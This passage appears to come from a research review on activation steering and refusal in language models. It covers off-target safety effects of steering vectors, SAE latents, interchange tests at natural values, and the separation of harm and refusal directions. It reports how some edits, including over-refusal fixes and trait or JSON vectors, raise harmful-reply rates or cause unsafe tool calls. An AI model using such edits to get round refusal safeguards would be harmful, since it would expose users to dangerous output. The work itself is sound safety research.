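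Steering doesn't always have side effects this large. In *Steering Safely or Off a Cliff?*, Goyal and Daumé (2026) tried to reduce over-refusal in four chat models with 2 to 8 billion parameters. They compared five ways of computing the edit, including a difference in means and a probe's weights. Besides over-refusal, they measured general ability, refusal of ordinary harmful requests, and refusal of disguised ones.

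Four of the five methods changed MMLU by between −7 and +3 percentage points and GSM8K by between −4 and +7, and none of these changes was statistically significant. With 500 test questions, though, a real loss of a few points could easily go undetected. The fifth method, a vector trained directly to make compliant replies more likely, lowered Qwen2.5-7B's MMLU score from 62% to 33%. Steering also mostly preserved refusal of ordinary harmful requests, though refusal rates fell by up to 10 points in the two Llama models.

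Safety on the disguised requests fell by 5 to 30 points in every model under every method. This includes a method that first removes from the over-refusal direction whatever it shares with the direction for real refusals, even though that method kept safety on ordinary harmful requests within 5 points of the baseline. An isolation score from familiar prompts can therefore be high even when the edit changes important behavior on other prompts. Goyal and Daumé found that the states of disguised harmful requests lie closer to those of harmless requests, so an edit that makes the model comply with borderline harmless requests may easily affect disguised harmful ones too.

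This result doesn't contradict O'Brien and colleagues, because the two experiments differ in many ways. Goyal and Daumé lowered refusal instead of raising it, and they left out SAE latents because earlier work had found that steering with them can degrade ability. They also chose the layer and strength to keep compliance with harmful requests low, and their edits changed behaviour less. In Llama 3.1 8B, compliance with over-refused prompts like those used for training rose by 4 to 10 points, while O'Brien and colleagues raised refusals by 32 to 38. Testing whether SAE latents are the problem would require comparing a latent with a difference in means in the same model and layer, at strengths that change refusal by the same amount.

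### Vectors for unrelated traits

Edits that don't target refusal can also change it. Li, Fastowski and colleagues (2026), in *Analysing the Safety Pitfalls of Steering Vectors*, steered six models from the Llama-2, Gemma and Qwen2.5 families with vectors for nine traits, such as sycophancy, openness and survival instinct. Each vector was the mean difference between the model's states on an answer that shows the trait and an answer to the same multiple-choice question that doesn't. They scaled each vector by factors from −1.5 to 1.5 and measured how often the model gave a harmful reply to a harmful request.

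The rate usually moved by less than 15 points on unmodified requests, but by up to 57 points when the researchers added simple wording that discourages refusal. The direction of the change was hard to predict from a trait's meaning. Steering towards sycophancy generally made harmful replies more common, but so did steering with a vector for self-awareness, while a vector for coordinating with other AI systems made them rarer.

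Overlap with the refusal direction was a much better guide. For each vector, Li and colleagues computed its cosine with a refusal direction obtained by Arditi and colleagues' method, and compared this with

slope = [harmful-reply rate at +1.5 − harmful-reply rate at −1.5] / 3

On unmodified requests, the correlation was between −0.78 and −0.96 in all six models, so vectors that point towards refusal made harmful replies rarer. The correlation was similarly strong with the added wording, except for one of the wording's two versions in Qwen2.5-3B, where it was 0.15. Each correlation is based on only nine vectors, but the pattern is consistent across models.

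They then applied directional ablation to each vector before adding it, which removed its overlap with the refusal direction r. This reduced the average size of the shift by only 11% to 25%, depending on the model. Removing the overlap can have a small effect despite a strong correlation if the vectors that overlap with r also overlap with something else that affects refusal. For example, suppose the shift is c + 4d, where c is a vector's overlap with r and d is its overlap with another direction. If d equals c for every vector, the shift is 5c, which correlates perfectly with c. Yet removing the overlap with r leaves 4d, or 80% of the shift.

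Some of the remaining shift may also be noise. In Llama-2 7B, the average shift on unmodified requests fell from 1.54 to 1.16 points. With about 100 requests, both averages amount to between one and two replies. If almost any push flips a borderline reply or two, removing one component can't reduce the average to zero.

*Steering Externalities* (Xiong, He and colleagues, 2026) reports similar effects from vectors that a developer might add to make a model more useful. A vector for complying with harmless requests raised the rate of harmful replies in Llama-3 8B from 2% to 38.5%. A vector for replying in JSON, a data format, raised the rate in Llama-2 7B from 0% to 11.5%. The JSON edit sets each state's reading to the average for prompts that ask for JSON, so an abnormally large reading can't explain the increase. Both vectors moved the states of harmful prompts towards those of harmless ones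 and changed the model's predictions most over the first few tokens of the reply. The JSON vector may reduce refusal through a detour, the format of the reply, because a reply that opens with a bracket doesn't open with "I'm sorry".

### Does overlap with the refusal direction explain the effect?

Li and colleagues found that a vector's overlap with a refusal direction predicts how far it shifts refusal, but Korznikov and colleagues found SAE latents that lowered refusal despite having almost no overlap with a known refusal direction. Both findings can be true, because the experiments used different vectors, strengths and layers.

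Overlap can predict differences only between vectors whose overlaps differ. The trait vectors' overlaps with the refusal direction ranged from clearly negative to clearly positive, whereas the latents' overlaps were all near zero. Korznikov and colleagues also used pushes about half as long as the state or longer, which can weaken refusal by shrinking every other reading. Li and colleagues used pushes of at most 1.5 times a natural difference between two answers, which is probably much shorter. The effects without overlap were also small, so overlap could still have a larger effect.

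The layer matters because overlap at the steered layer measures only the vector's direct contribution to the refusal direction. Later layers can turn a vector with little overlap into a change along that direction, which Li and colleagues suggest is one reason removing the overlap had so little effect. *Refusal Lives Downstream of Persona in Chat Models* describes a possible example.

In this 2026 paper, a persona vector has a cosine of only −0.18 with the refusal direction in a Llama model and −0.28 in a Qwen model at the steered layer. If later layers compute refusal partly from the persona, steering with the vector could change refusal far more than this overlap suggests.

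Li and colleagues also suggest that refusal involves several directions, so a vector perpendicular to r can still overlap with the others. Joad and colleagues computed one direction from harmless prompts that the model refused and harmless prompts that it answered. Its cosine with the usual refusal direction was about 0.10, but rose to 0.39 with a different reference set. A vector could therefore change over-refusal while appearing unrelated to refusal. *Fast Multi-dimensional Refusal Subspaces via RFM-AGOP* (2026) gives weaker evidence for multiple directions. In Qwen3-8B, steering along the second of five refusal directions produced some refusals but soon made the text incoherent, and steering along the fifth produced none.

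One experiment could decide between these explanations. In a single model and layer, the researcher would build vectors of equal length with chosen overlaps, v = cr + √(1 − c²)u, where u has length one and is perpendicular to r. The choices for u would include trait vectors, SAE latents and random vectors, each with its overlap removed. The informative case is c = 0, tested with a push of natural size, with a longer push, and with the natural push while holding later layers' readings along their own refusal directions at their unedited values. The explanations predict different results:

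| What changes refusal when c = 0 | Natural push | Longer push | Natural push, later readings held |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing, because only direct overlap matters | no change | no change | no change |
| Length of the push | no change | change | no change |
| Later layers rebuild the refusal signal | change | change | no change |
| Other refusal directions or a detour | change | change | change |

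### Crowded neighbourhoods in a sparse autoencoder

Some of the overlap between SAE latents can be measured before steering. If two decoder directions have a cosine of c, moving the activation by α along one raises its projection onto the other by αc. *Look Before You Steer* (Khan, Channawar and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a latent is easier to steer when other decoder directions lie close to its own. For each latent, the study found the smallest steering coefficient on a fixed grid that raised the refusal rate on 100 safety-related prompts by 10 percentage points. It measured crowding as the latent's average cosine with the 50 nearest decoder directions.

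In Gemma 2 2B, more crowded latents tended to need a smaller coefficient to reach the threshold. With an SAE of about 65,000 latents at layer 20, the rank correlation was ρ = −0.435 across the 89 latents that reached it, so crowding accounts for only about 19% of the variation in rank. The correlation was −0.546 in the 9B model at layer 20, about −0.2 in Llama 3.1 8B, and close to zero in Qwen3-8B among latents that reached the threshold.

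Steering a latent may cause refusals partly by changing its neighbours. In one analysis of 73 latents, the neighbours of easily steered latents were 3.4 times as aligned with the average refusal direction as the neighbours of the others. If steering a latent named "harm" causes refusals mainly by changing its neighbours, the named latent's effect is mostly indirect, even if those neighbours belong to the model's usual refusal mechanism. Clamping the neighbours at their unedited activations while steering the latent would test this.

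Khan and colleagues left off-target effects for later work, and their results don't imply that steering crowded latents causes worse ones. A crowded latent moves its neighbours more at a given coefficient, but it needs a smaller coefficient. The average neighbour's reading shifts by 1.2 whether the crowding score is 0.40 and the coefficient is 3, or the score is 0.24 and the coefficient is 5. Khan and colleagues plan to measure changes on unrelated benchmarks twice, once at the smallest effective coefficient for each latent and once at a coefficient of 1 for all of them.

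## Installing, removing and restoring a feature at its natural values

A steering experiment can pass every control for size and side effects without showing whether the feature affects refusal at the values it takes on ordinary prompts. Che and Li test for effects at such values by copying a feature's value from an input that shows a behaviour into a matched input that doesn't, copying it the other way, and restoring it after an earlier edit has disturbed it. Most of their experiments concern knowledge abstention, but the same tests would work on a harm latent or a refusal direction.

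### The fractions behind sufficiency and use

For each of their four claims, Che and Li ask for more evidence than steering papers usually provide. Association requires the feature to separate the two kinds of input on new data, with its location and the labels fixed beforehand. Control requires the researcher to measure the value the edit produces and compare it with the natural range. Sufficiency and use require edits that stay at natural values, and Che and Li express the results as fractions of the natural difference in behaviour.

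Each pair has a comparison input c₀, such as a harmless request, and a target input c₁, such as a harmful one. Let Z₀ and Z₁ be the feature's natural values on the two inputs, and let Y(c, z) be the behaviour on input c when the researcher sets the feature to z. The natural contrast is the average difference between the unedited inputs:

Δ = E[Y(c₁, Z₁) − Y(c₀, Z₀)]

Installation gives the comparison input the target's value, and removal gives the target input the comparison's value:

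installation = E[Y(c₀, Z₁) − Y(c₀, Z₀)] / Δ

removal = E[Y(c₁, Z₁) − Y(c₁, Z₀)] / Δ

An installation fraction of 1 means that copying the target's value into the comparison inputs reproduces the target's average behaviour. Che and Li call this fraction the sufficiency strength. The two inputs in a pair always come from different conditions, so a swap that has no effect scores 0.

Downstream rescue starts with an edit at an earlier point in the model that changes both the feature and the behaviour on the target input. The researcher leaves that edit in place, restores the feature to Z₁ further on, and measures how much of the lost behaviour returns:

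rescue = E[Y(after restoring) − Y(earlier edit only)] / E[Y(c₁, Z₁) − Y(earlier edit only)]

Che and Li define the use strength as the larger of the removal and rescue fractions, because each test can miss a feature that the model uses. Suppose features A and B are both 1 on harmful prompts and both 0 on harmless ones, and the researcher tests only A. The results depend on how the model combines the two:

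| The model refuses when | Installing A | Removing A | Restoring A after an earlier edit sets both to 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A or B is 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| A and B are both 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

If either feature A or feature B is enough to trigger a refusal, removing A has no effect because B still triggers it. If the model needs both, restoring A alone has no effect because B is still 0. The model uses A in both cases, and taking the larger of the removal and restoration fractions detects this, but it also biases the estimate upwards. If both true fractions were zero and the two estimates were independent, the larger estimate would still be positive three times in four. The separate fractions and their intervals are therefore more informative than the larger fraction alone.

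### Entity latents within and beyond their natural range

The main features that Che and Li tested come from *Do I Know This Entity?* (Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues, 2024), which looked for the signal a model uses to recognise things it has facts about. Ferrando and colleagues asked the Gemma 2 2B base model to complete facts about basketball players, films, cities and songs. They counted an entity as known if the model got at least two facts right and as unknown if it got them all wrong. They then searched for the SAE latents that best separated the two groups at the last token of the entity's name, and found one that is more active on known entities and another that is more active on unknown ones.

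Steering the chat version of the model with the unknown-entity latent made it abstain on nearly every question about unknown entities. Steering with the known-entity latent made it invent facts about a player who doesn't exist. The latents came from an autoencoder trained on the base model, so Ferrando and colleagues suggested that chat training had repurposed an existing mechanism.

Che and Li confirmed that the two latents distinguish known from unknown entities and that steering changes how often the model abstains. On 800 held-out entities, the known-entity latent was more active on a random known entity than on a random unknown one about 87% of the time, and the unknown-entity latent was more active on the unknown entity about 75% of the time. They then repeated the published steering, which adds the unknown-entity latent's decoder direction at about twice the norm of the residual stream,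 from the entity's last token to the end of the prompt. Abstention on 400 questions about unknown entities rose from 33.0% to 79.0%. Scoring the steered answers by matching stock phrases, as the original study did, would have given 92.3%, so part of the near-universal abstention it reported came from its scoring method.

For the dose study, Che and Li took 400 new questions about unknown entities and set the same latent to a chosen value at the entity's last token only. The natural target was the 95th percentile of the latent's unedited values on a separate set of questions. The high target was the value that the published steering produces at that token.

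| Edit to the unknown-entity latent | Value at the entity token | Tokens edited | Abstention | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4.8 (median) | none | 37.0% | |
| Natural target | 15.5 | one | 38.5% | +1.5 |
| High target | 117.8 | one | 49.0% | +12.0 |
| Published steering | 117.8 (median) | entity token to end of prompt | 79.0% | +46.0 |

(The published steering ran on the earlier set of questions, with its baseline of 33.0%.)

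The high target is 3.7 times the highest unedited value on the new questions, which was 31.7. The natural target has little effect, with a 95% interval from −1.2 to +4.2 points, even though it moves a typical reading by about 10.7, more than twice the average gap of 4.6 between matched questions about unknown and known entities.

The drop from +46.0 to +12.0 has a different cause. Both edits set the latent to about the same value at the entity token, but the published edit also changes the later tokens, and most of its effect seems to depend on them. Che and Li didn't report setting the latent to natural values at all of those tokens. Their result shows that a natural value at one token barely changes abstention, but natural values at several tokens might change it more.

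A second experiment tested the known-entity latent using only values it takes naturally. A model may recognise a video game as "Battlefield Play4Free" but not as "BFP4F", and the latent is more active on the familiar name. Over 500 such pairs, using the common name raised answer accuracy by 11.2 points. Copying the entire residual-stream state from the common-name prompt into the rare-name prompt at the corresponding token raised it by 10.6 points. Copying only the latent's value changed it by −0.2 points, with an interval from −2.0 to +1.6. The state at that token therefore contains information that improves the answer, but this latent doesn't carry a detectable share of it.

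### How much of the contrast each feature carries

Che and Li applied the paired tests to these two latents and to several other features. The table gives each fraction with its 95% interval.

| Feature | Installation | Removal | Rescue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma unknown-entity latent | 0.12 (−0.10 to 0.34) | 0.07 (−0.12 to 0.29) | not run |
| Gemma known-entity latent | 0.05 (−0.15 to 0.24) | 0.20 (0.00 to 0.39) | not run |
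| Gemma known–unknown direction | 0.27 (0.12 to 0.42) | 0.61 (0.46 to 0.77) | 0.09 (0.00 to 0.23) |
| Llama known–unknown direction | 0.89 (0.84 to 0.95) | 0.07 (0.02 to 0.12) | 0.26 (0.12 to 0.40) |
| Subject–verb agreement features | 0.95 (0.92 to 0.97) | 0.95 (0.91 to 0.98) | 0.88 (0.81 to 0.93) |

All four intervals for the latents include zero. The intervals are wide because the test had only 148 pairs, so the latents could still account for a third of the contrast. But the data rule out either latent accounting for most of it at this token.

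The weak results might mean that the autoencoder failed to isolate familiarity, rather than that the model doesn't use it. To check, Che and Li fitted difference-in-means directions between known and unknown entities in Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.1 8B, then tested them on held-out entities. The table shows the share of questions on which each model abstained.

| Question and edit | Llama (400 pairs) | Gemma (148 pairs) |
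|---|---|---|
| Known entity, no edit | 30.0% | 30.4% |
| Known entity, unknown entity's value installed | 70.0% | 37.8% |
| Unknown entity, no edit | 74.75% | 58.1% |
| Unknown entity, known entity's value in its place | 71.75% | 41.2% |
| Unknown entity, earlier edit only | 62.25% | 43.2% |
| Unknown entity, earlier edit, direction restored | 65.5% | 44.6% |

Llama's natural contrast in abstention is 74.75 − 30.0 = 44.75 points. Installing the feature raises abstention by 40 points, or 0.89 of the contrast, while removing it lowers abstention by only 3 points, or 0.07. Gemma's natural contrast is 27.7 points. Installing the feature raises abstention by 7.4 points, or 0.27 of the contrast, and removing it lowers abstention by 16.9 points, or 0.61.

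A steering experiment that only tried to increase abstention would have made Llama's direction look like the mechanism and Gemma's look weak. Removing the direction gives the opposite ranking. Llama's installation and removal results resemble the model in which either A or B is enough. The direction's natural value can produce abstention, but other parts of the state keep Llama abstaining after the direction has changed. Gemma's results are closer to the model in which both A and B are needed.

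The rescue results for Llama complicate the idea that the direction is one of several redundant signals, because restoring it should then have brought back most of the lost abstentions. The earlier edit, at layer 12, removed 50 abstentions out of 400, and restoring the direction at layer 15 recovered a net 13 of them. The earlier edit may have changed something else that the direction's effect depends on, but these data can't confirm that. Gemma's rescue fraction of 0.09 is even less certain because it comes from 2 recovered abstentions out of 22.

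Che and Li caution that later layers may compensate for an edit, in which case removal and rescue would understate how much the model relies on the direction. The location of the edit could also matter, because a model that had already copied the information to other tokens wouldn't need it at the entity's name. They edited only one token, at layer 15 in both models, which is proportionally deeper in Gemma (26 layers) than in Llama (32 layers).

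Subject–verb agreement is an example of a clear pass. Marks, Rager and colleagues, in *Sparse Feature Circuits* (2025), identified SAE features that affect whether the small model Pythia-70M continues "The nurse" with "is" and "The nurses" with "are". Che and Li treated 147 of these features, spread over six layers, as a single set. They wrote new test sentences because 113 of the 120 original test items repeated content from the training data. They measured the behaviour as the log-odds of the singular verb against the plural one, which averaged −3.21 after plural nouns and +4.10 after singular ones, a difference of 7.32.

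Installing the singular values after plural nouns moved the average from −3.21 to +3.71, and removing them after singular nouns moved it from +4.10 to −2.85. Because errors can cancel out in an average, Che and Li also looked at individual pairs. After installation, the model preferred the singular verb in 229 of 232 pairs.

This test was easier to pass than the entity tests, because an edit to 147 features at six layers can change far more of the state than an edit to one latent or one direction. But random sets, matched for the number of features and how often they are active, moved the log-odds by only 0.28 to 0.65 with edits about half as large, so the size of the edit can't explain a shift of almost 7. The rescue fraction of 0.88 measures recovery from a smaller disturbance, since the earlier edit removed only about a sixth of the contrast.

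### Update rules

When researchers copy a feature value, how they change the residual stream affects the results. For a direction, Che and Li use the one-dimensional swap from distributed alignment search, which changes only the residual stream's component along that direction.

An SAE latent is less straightforward because the encoder measures it with one vector and the decoder writes it with another. Che and Li compared two update rules on the agreement features. Write zⱼ for the current activation of feature j, zⱼ* for the requested one and dⱼ for its decoder direction. The decoder update is

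h′ = h + Σⱼ (zⱼ* − zⱼ)dⱼ

After this edit, running the encoder on h′ may not return the requested activations. The encoder-constrained update instead searches for a change to h that makes the encoder return them to within 0.001.

| | Decoder update | Encoder-constrained update |
|---|---|---|
| Largest average error in the re-encoded activations, installation | 0.21 | 0.0000003 |
| Pairs with the target's preferred verb after installation | 229 of 232 | 230 of 232 |
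| Average error in log-odds after installation | 0.60 | 1.48 |
| Installation fraction | 0.95 | 0.80 |
| Removal fraction | 0.95 | 0.98 |
| Rescue fraction | 0.88 | 0.56 |

The encoder-constrained update matched the requested activations almost perfectly but reproduced the behaviour less well, except under removal. Che and Li attribute this to later layers reading the residual stream rather than the encoder's output. As a two-dimensional example, suppose the encoder multiplies a state's first coordinate by 1.125 and ignores the second, and the decoder direction is (0.8, 0.6). To raise the activation by 5, the decoder update adds (4, 3), but the encoder's activation rises by only 4.5. Adding about (4.44, 0) would raise it by the full 5. But if a later component reads the second coordinate, only the decoder update changes that component's input, by 3.

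The single entity latents needed a correction because adding one unit of the unknown-entity latent's decoder direction raises its own reading by only about 0.28. Che and Li therefore made the edit about 3.5 times as long as a plain decoder update. The latent reached the requested values, so the weak results in the dose study and the paired tests aren't due to edits that were too small to reach them. A plain decoder update would presumably have changed abstention even less.

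The update rule also matters for directions. When Che and Li wrote the known–unknown directions through SAE decoders, about three quarters of the edit's length was perpendicular to the direction. Setting the reading directly cut that to about 1% or less. Anyone who clamps a harm latent to a natural value should therefore also report the encoder's reading afterwards and how the residual stream changed. Otherwise, a second laboratory could install the same value in the same latent and get a different refusal rate.

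### The refusal direction used as a control

Che and Li also tested a refusal direction, mainly to check that their method could detect an effect at natural values. They fitted it in Gemma 2 2B using Arditi and colleagues' difference-in-means recipe, but with pairs of prompts that differed only in an instruction to answer or to refuse, rather than with harmful requests. The direction may therefore represent being told to refuse, which doesn't require any judgement about harm.

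| Edit to the direction's reading | Where | Change in refusal, in points (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| Set to the average for prompts that say to refuse | one layer, one token | +29.0 (18 to 39) |
| Set to the average for prompts that say to answer | one layer, one token | −6.0 (−11 to −2) |
| Set to zero | one layer, one token | −5.0 (−10 to −1) |
| Ablated | all layers, all tokens | −45.0 (−55 to −35) |

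The first result shows that an edit within the natural range can produce many refusals, even at one token. The next two show that the model can mostly do without the direction at that token. Setting the reading to zero there had about the same effect as setting it to the average for "answer" prompts, so the much larger effect of full ablation probably comes from editing more places and not from zero being an abnormal value. (Zero could still be abnormal at other layers.)

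In their 2024 experiment, Arditi and colleagues added the refusal direction at one layer but ablated it at every layer. Che and Li's results have the same asymmetry. If refusal depended on the direction at a single location, editing that location should have been enough to suppress refusal.

But Che and Li didn't run the full paired test on this direction. They used class averages instead of values from matched prompts, ran no downstream rescue, and reported no natural contrast for these prompts. Without that contrast, we can't tell whether the 29 points are a third of the difference between the two kinds of prompt or nearly all of it. The test also used only 100 prompts, and a 3-billion-parameter model judged which replies were refusals.

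### Natural-sized edits on harmful requests

Che and Li's abstention results are only an indirect guide to refusals of harmful requests, because *A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals* (2026) finds separable directions for the two behaviors. It also reports that steering with these directions leads models to give different reasons for refusing. The directions are only partly separate, since each one raised refusal on both kinds of prompt in the paper's Llama model. A full test for harmful requests would copy one feature's value from harmful requests to matched harmless ones and vice versa, then restore the feature's value after an earlier edit. Several experiments do part of this.

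The earliest example is *Refusal mechanisms*, an Alignment Forum post about Llama-2-7b-chat. Each prompt asked how to make an object, 16 of them harmful and 16 harmless. The experiment copied the whole residual-stream state at layer 9, at one token of the prompt template, from a run on a harmful request into a run on a request about pie. The model then refused, but its refusal was still about pies, so the edit had changed the apparent harmfulness without changing the topic.

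The researchers traced much of this effect to six attention heads. When they gave the heads their natural outputs from a harmful run, the model agreed to help with the pie but warned against illegal ingredients. It refused outright only when they doubled those outputs. They reported in the comments on *Refusal mechanisms* that the model still refused a harmful prompt when they gave the heads their outputs from a harmless run or ablated the heads. Che and Li found the same asymmetry for abstention in Llama, though the evidence for it in refusal is a handful of example replies.

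Nguyen, Dras and Naseem (2026) used many more pairs in *Beyond Shallow Alignment*. They fine-tuned Llama, Gemma and Qwen base models of 8 to 9 billion parameters with three methods and swapped internal states between 256 harmful and harmless prompts. In every case, swapping entire layers had the largest effect late in the network. This is weak evidence about a harm variable, because a late state at the last token already contains most of what determines the next word.

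Their swaps of individual components give better evidence of how far a result might generalise. In Llama, the most influential component after ordinary fine-tuning was an attention head at layer 30 that worked against refusal, with an effect of −0.33. After fine-tuning on written safety reasoning, it was the MLP at layer 31, with an effect of +0.90. A feature that passes the tests in one chat model could therefore fail them in another built on the same base model. These swaps use natural values, but a whole component can carry information about topic and wording as well as harmfulness.

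Marshall, Scherlis and Belrose (2024), in *Refusal in LLMs is an Affine Function*, edited only the refusal direction. They removed each state's reading along it and substituted a chosen one:

new reading = harmless average + α × (harmful average − harmless average)

Setting α = 0 gives every prompt the feature's average value on harmless prompts, which removes the feature from harmful ones. Setting α = 1 gives every prompt the average value on harmful prompts, which installs the feature in harmless ones. If the direction alone determined refusal, the model would refuse harmful and harmless prompts equally often at any given α. In Llama 3 8B, the two refusal rates nearly matched only at about α = −0.5 and α = 1.5.

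In the earlier two-dimensional example, the harmless and harmful averages are 2.2 and 7.2, so those settings correspond to readings of −0.3 and 9.7, both outside the range of the four prompts. At the averages, something else in the state still affected whether the model refused. Marshall and colleagues measured the averages at the last token of the prompt but applied them at every token. Other values might be normal at other tokens, so the edit could be stronger or weaker than a true interchange.

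Zhang, Zandsalimy and Sushmita (2026) used more closely matched prompts in *Which Words a Model Fears*. They made two versions of each of 96 prompts by appending a word unrelated to the request, either a harm-related word such as "bomb" or a neutral word of similar length such as "garden". In Qwen3.5-4B, they took the difference between the two versions' states at the last two tokens before the reply, averaged it over some of the prompts and words, and tested this average shift on the prompts and words they had left out.

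Subtracting half of the average shift from the version with the harm word lowered refusal by 8.0 points. Adding half to the version with the neutral word raised it by 8.6 points. The two edits exactly cancel the average difference between the versions. Their effects are nearly equal in size, unlike most of Che and Li's. A random direction, scaled to disturb the model's predictions on benign prompts by the same amount, had almost no effect.

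A larger edit, 1.5 times each model's average shift, removed between 41% and 92% of the extra refusals caused by the word in eight models. This edit exceeds the average natural difference, so it doesn't give a removal fraction in Che and Li's sense. The direction may also be mislabeled. An irrelevant word doesn't make a request harmful, so the direction may represent alarming vocabulary, the rival hypothesis in the earlier example about killing a stalled program.

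Only *Behavior Beyond Text* (Gupta, Saha and colleagues, 2026) copies a single direction's value from one matched prompt to another, and both of its prompts are harmful. The researchers compared requests in ordinary chat with similar requests to a model that could call software tools, for example to place a trade or retrieve a patient's record. Models often refused in chat but made an unsafe call when they had tools. In all five models, a lower value along a refusal direction predicted unsafe calls fairly well. The researchers then replaced the value on each tool prompt with the value from its matched chat prompt.

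| Model | Unsafe calls that the edit prevented | Prevented because the model made no call |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B | 24% | 15% |
| Mistral 7B | 20% | 13% |
| Command R 7B | 34% | 29% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 90% | 87% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 13% | 9% |

Setting the direction to its natural chat value prevented only a minority of the unsafe calls in four of the five models, despite the strong association. It prevented 90% of them in Gemma, but Gemma had made unsafe calls on only 13% of the 300 prompts, so that figure is based on about 40 cases. When the edited models still made a call, it was unsafe at least 80% of the time. The direction seems to affect whether a model makes a call more than whether the call is safe.

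The choice of directions may also have limited how many unsafe calls steering prevented. Gupta and colleagues chose each model's layer by the distance between its average activations on harmful and benign prompts. Four of the five resulting directions failed Arditi and colleagues' test, which requires that ablation leave predictions on harmless prompts nearly unchanged. Ablation even raised Qwen's refusal rate from 78% to 94%. Adding the natural gap between harmful and benign prompts made Qwen refuse 33% of benign requests and Llama 24%, but Mistral refused none and Gemma 1%.

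None of these experiments installs, removes and restores one feature's own value across matched harmful and harmless requests. Such a test could give more precise fractions than Che and Li got for abstention, because the natural contrast is usually larger. With 148 pairs, the effect of installing their unknown-entity latent was uncertain by about ±6 points, or ±0.22 as a fraction of the 27.7-point contrast. If a model refused 95% of the harmful prompts and 2% of the harmless ones, the same ±6 points would be only about ±0.07 of the contrast. The researcher should swap values between matched prompts first at one token, and then at every token from the end of the request to the start of the reply, matching each token to its counterpart. If removal worked only when done at every token, the model would be relying on the feature at several tokens at once, and a weak result at one token would not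 be evidence against the feature's role in refusal.

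## Whether the steered feature represents harm, refusal or something broader

A feature can pass the installation and removal tests and still be mislabeled. In the causal model X → H → R → Y, an edit can raise the refusal rate by making the model register requests as harmful (H), by changing its decision about whether to refuse (R), or merely by making refusal phrases more likely (the wording of Y). We can't tell from the refusal rate alone which of these happened.

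Other measurements can. As before, asking the model whether the request is harmful separates H from R. To separate the decision from its wording, a researcher could tell the model in another run that it may decline any request by writing "pass". The predictions for a harmless request are:

| What the edit changed | Reply to the request | "Is this request harmful?" | Reply when "pass" is allowed |
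|---|---|---|---|
| Recognition of harm | refusal | changes to yes | "pass" |
| Decision to refuse | refusal | stays no | "pass" |
| Refusal wording | refusal | stays no | a stock refusal phrase |

Steering can change how a model words a refusal without changing its decision to refuse. *Refusal Register is Causally Steerable* tested Gemma 2 9B on requests for things like its system prompt, which the model already refused without steering. Adding the difference between the model's mean activations on harmful and ordinary prompts, at its natural size, raised the number of safety-related terms, such as "harmful" and "illegal", from 2.55 to 7.11 per 100 tokens. Doubling the added vector raised it to 10.37, while random vectors of matching size left it between 1.13 and 2.16. The refusal rate stayed above 80% throughout. The test had only ten prompts, and its list of terms includes stock phrases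 such as "I cannot provide". Still, the direction was computed with Arditi and colleagues' method, so a "refusal direction" of this kind can affect how a model refuses as well as whether it does.

### Harmfulness and refusal at different tokens

The best-known attempt to separate harm from refusal is by Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*. They compared a model's state at the last token of the user's instruction with its state at the last token of the whole prompt, which comes after the template tokens that end the user's turn. At each token, they located the clusters formed by harmful requests the model refused and by harmless requests it answered. They then checked where the model's mistakes (harmful requests it answered and harmless requests it refused) fell relative to those clusters.

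Zhao and colleagues found that, at the last instruction token, the model's states for harmful requests it had answered were closer to those for other harmful requests, and its states for harmless requests it had refused were closer to those for other harmless ones. At the last prompt token, the pattern reversed. The states therefore group by harmfulness at the earlier token and by whether the model will refuse at the later one. With Qwen2, classifying requests by the state at the earlier token detected 75% of harmful requests disguised by persuasion, compared with 17.8% for Llama Guard 3, a separate safety classifier.

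The clusters show only that harmfulness can be decoded at one token and refusal at another. To test for causal effects, the researchers computed a harmfulness direction from the earlier token and a refusal direction from the later one. The cosine similarity between them was only about 0.1 in Llama 2. Adding either direction made Qwen2, Llama 2 and Llama 3 refuse harmless requests, so the researchers couldn't distinguish the two directions by refusal rate.

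They therefore designed a "reply inversion" task. It describes what the user wants, asks whether this could cause harm, and tells the model to answer "Certainly" if it could and "No" otherwise. Zhao and colleagues illustrate the results with these cases:

| Request | Edit | Answer before | Answer after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Make a cake | add harmfulness direction | No | Certainly |
| Make a cake | add refusal direction | No | No |
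| Make a bomb | subtract harmfulness direction | Certainly | No |
| Make a bomb | add refusal direction | Certainly | No |

The results are convincing evidence that the harmfulness direction does more than promote refusal phrases. Adding it to an ordinary request produces a refusal, but adding it here produces "Certainly", a word that usually opens a helpful reply.

The refusal direction is harder to interpret, because "No" is both the answer for a harmless request and a word of refusal. On the cake request, the model would answer "No" if its judgement hadn't changed, but also if the direction made "No" more likely. The bomb request suggests that the direction made "No" more likely, because if the model's "No" there reflected its judgement, the refusal direction would have made a bomb seem harmless, which is hardly plausible. A reader raised this ambiguity in the comments on *LLMs encode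 harmfulness and refusal separately*, a forum post about the paper. One of the researchers replied that the direction may elicit refusal words directly, and that without the fixed answers the steered model sometimes declines and sometimes says something like "No".

An easy improvement would be to label the answers A and B and swap their meanings on half of the prompts. A direction that represents harm should then move the answer towards whichever letter means "harmful", while one that represents refusal should have no consistent effect on the choice.

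Reply inversion resembles an interchange test of two variables, since changing H should produce a different answer from changing R, but the researchers added directions at a chosen strength instead of copying values from other requests. An interchange test could copy values from two kinds of request in their data, harmless requests that the model refuses (H = 0, R = 1) and harmful requests that it answers (H = 1, R = 0). Copying R from a refused harmless request into a harmless request that the model answers should cause a refusal without changing the model's judgement of harm.

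The size of the effect also varies between models. *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows* (Reblitz-Richardson, 2026) repeated the task and found that the harm direction flipped 33% of replies in Qwen2.5-14B and left the rest unchanged. In Llama 3.1 8B it first appeared to flip 23%, but in a rerun that matched the length of the push and added a random control, it flipped none and moved replies slightly towards "safe". The causal evidence from this replication therefore comes only from Qwen.

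### Harm latents and refusal latents

If a model refuses because it represents a request as harmful, changing its harm features should also change refusal features later in the computation. *Understanding Refusal in Language Models with Sparse Autoencoders* (Yeo, Prakash and colleagues, 2025) measured this in Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.1 8B. In each layer, the researchers took the ten SAE latents whose decoder directions were closest to the refusal direction, then ranked these by their estimated effect on the reply. They made a separate list for each of seven categories of harmful request. Seven latents in Gemma and ten in Llama appeared on all seven lists. The researchers called these refusal latents and the others harm latents.

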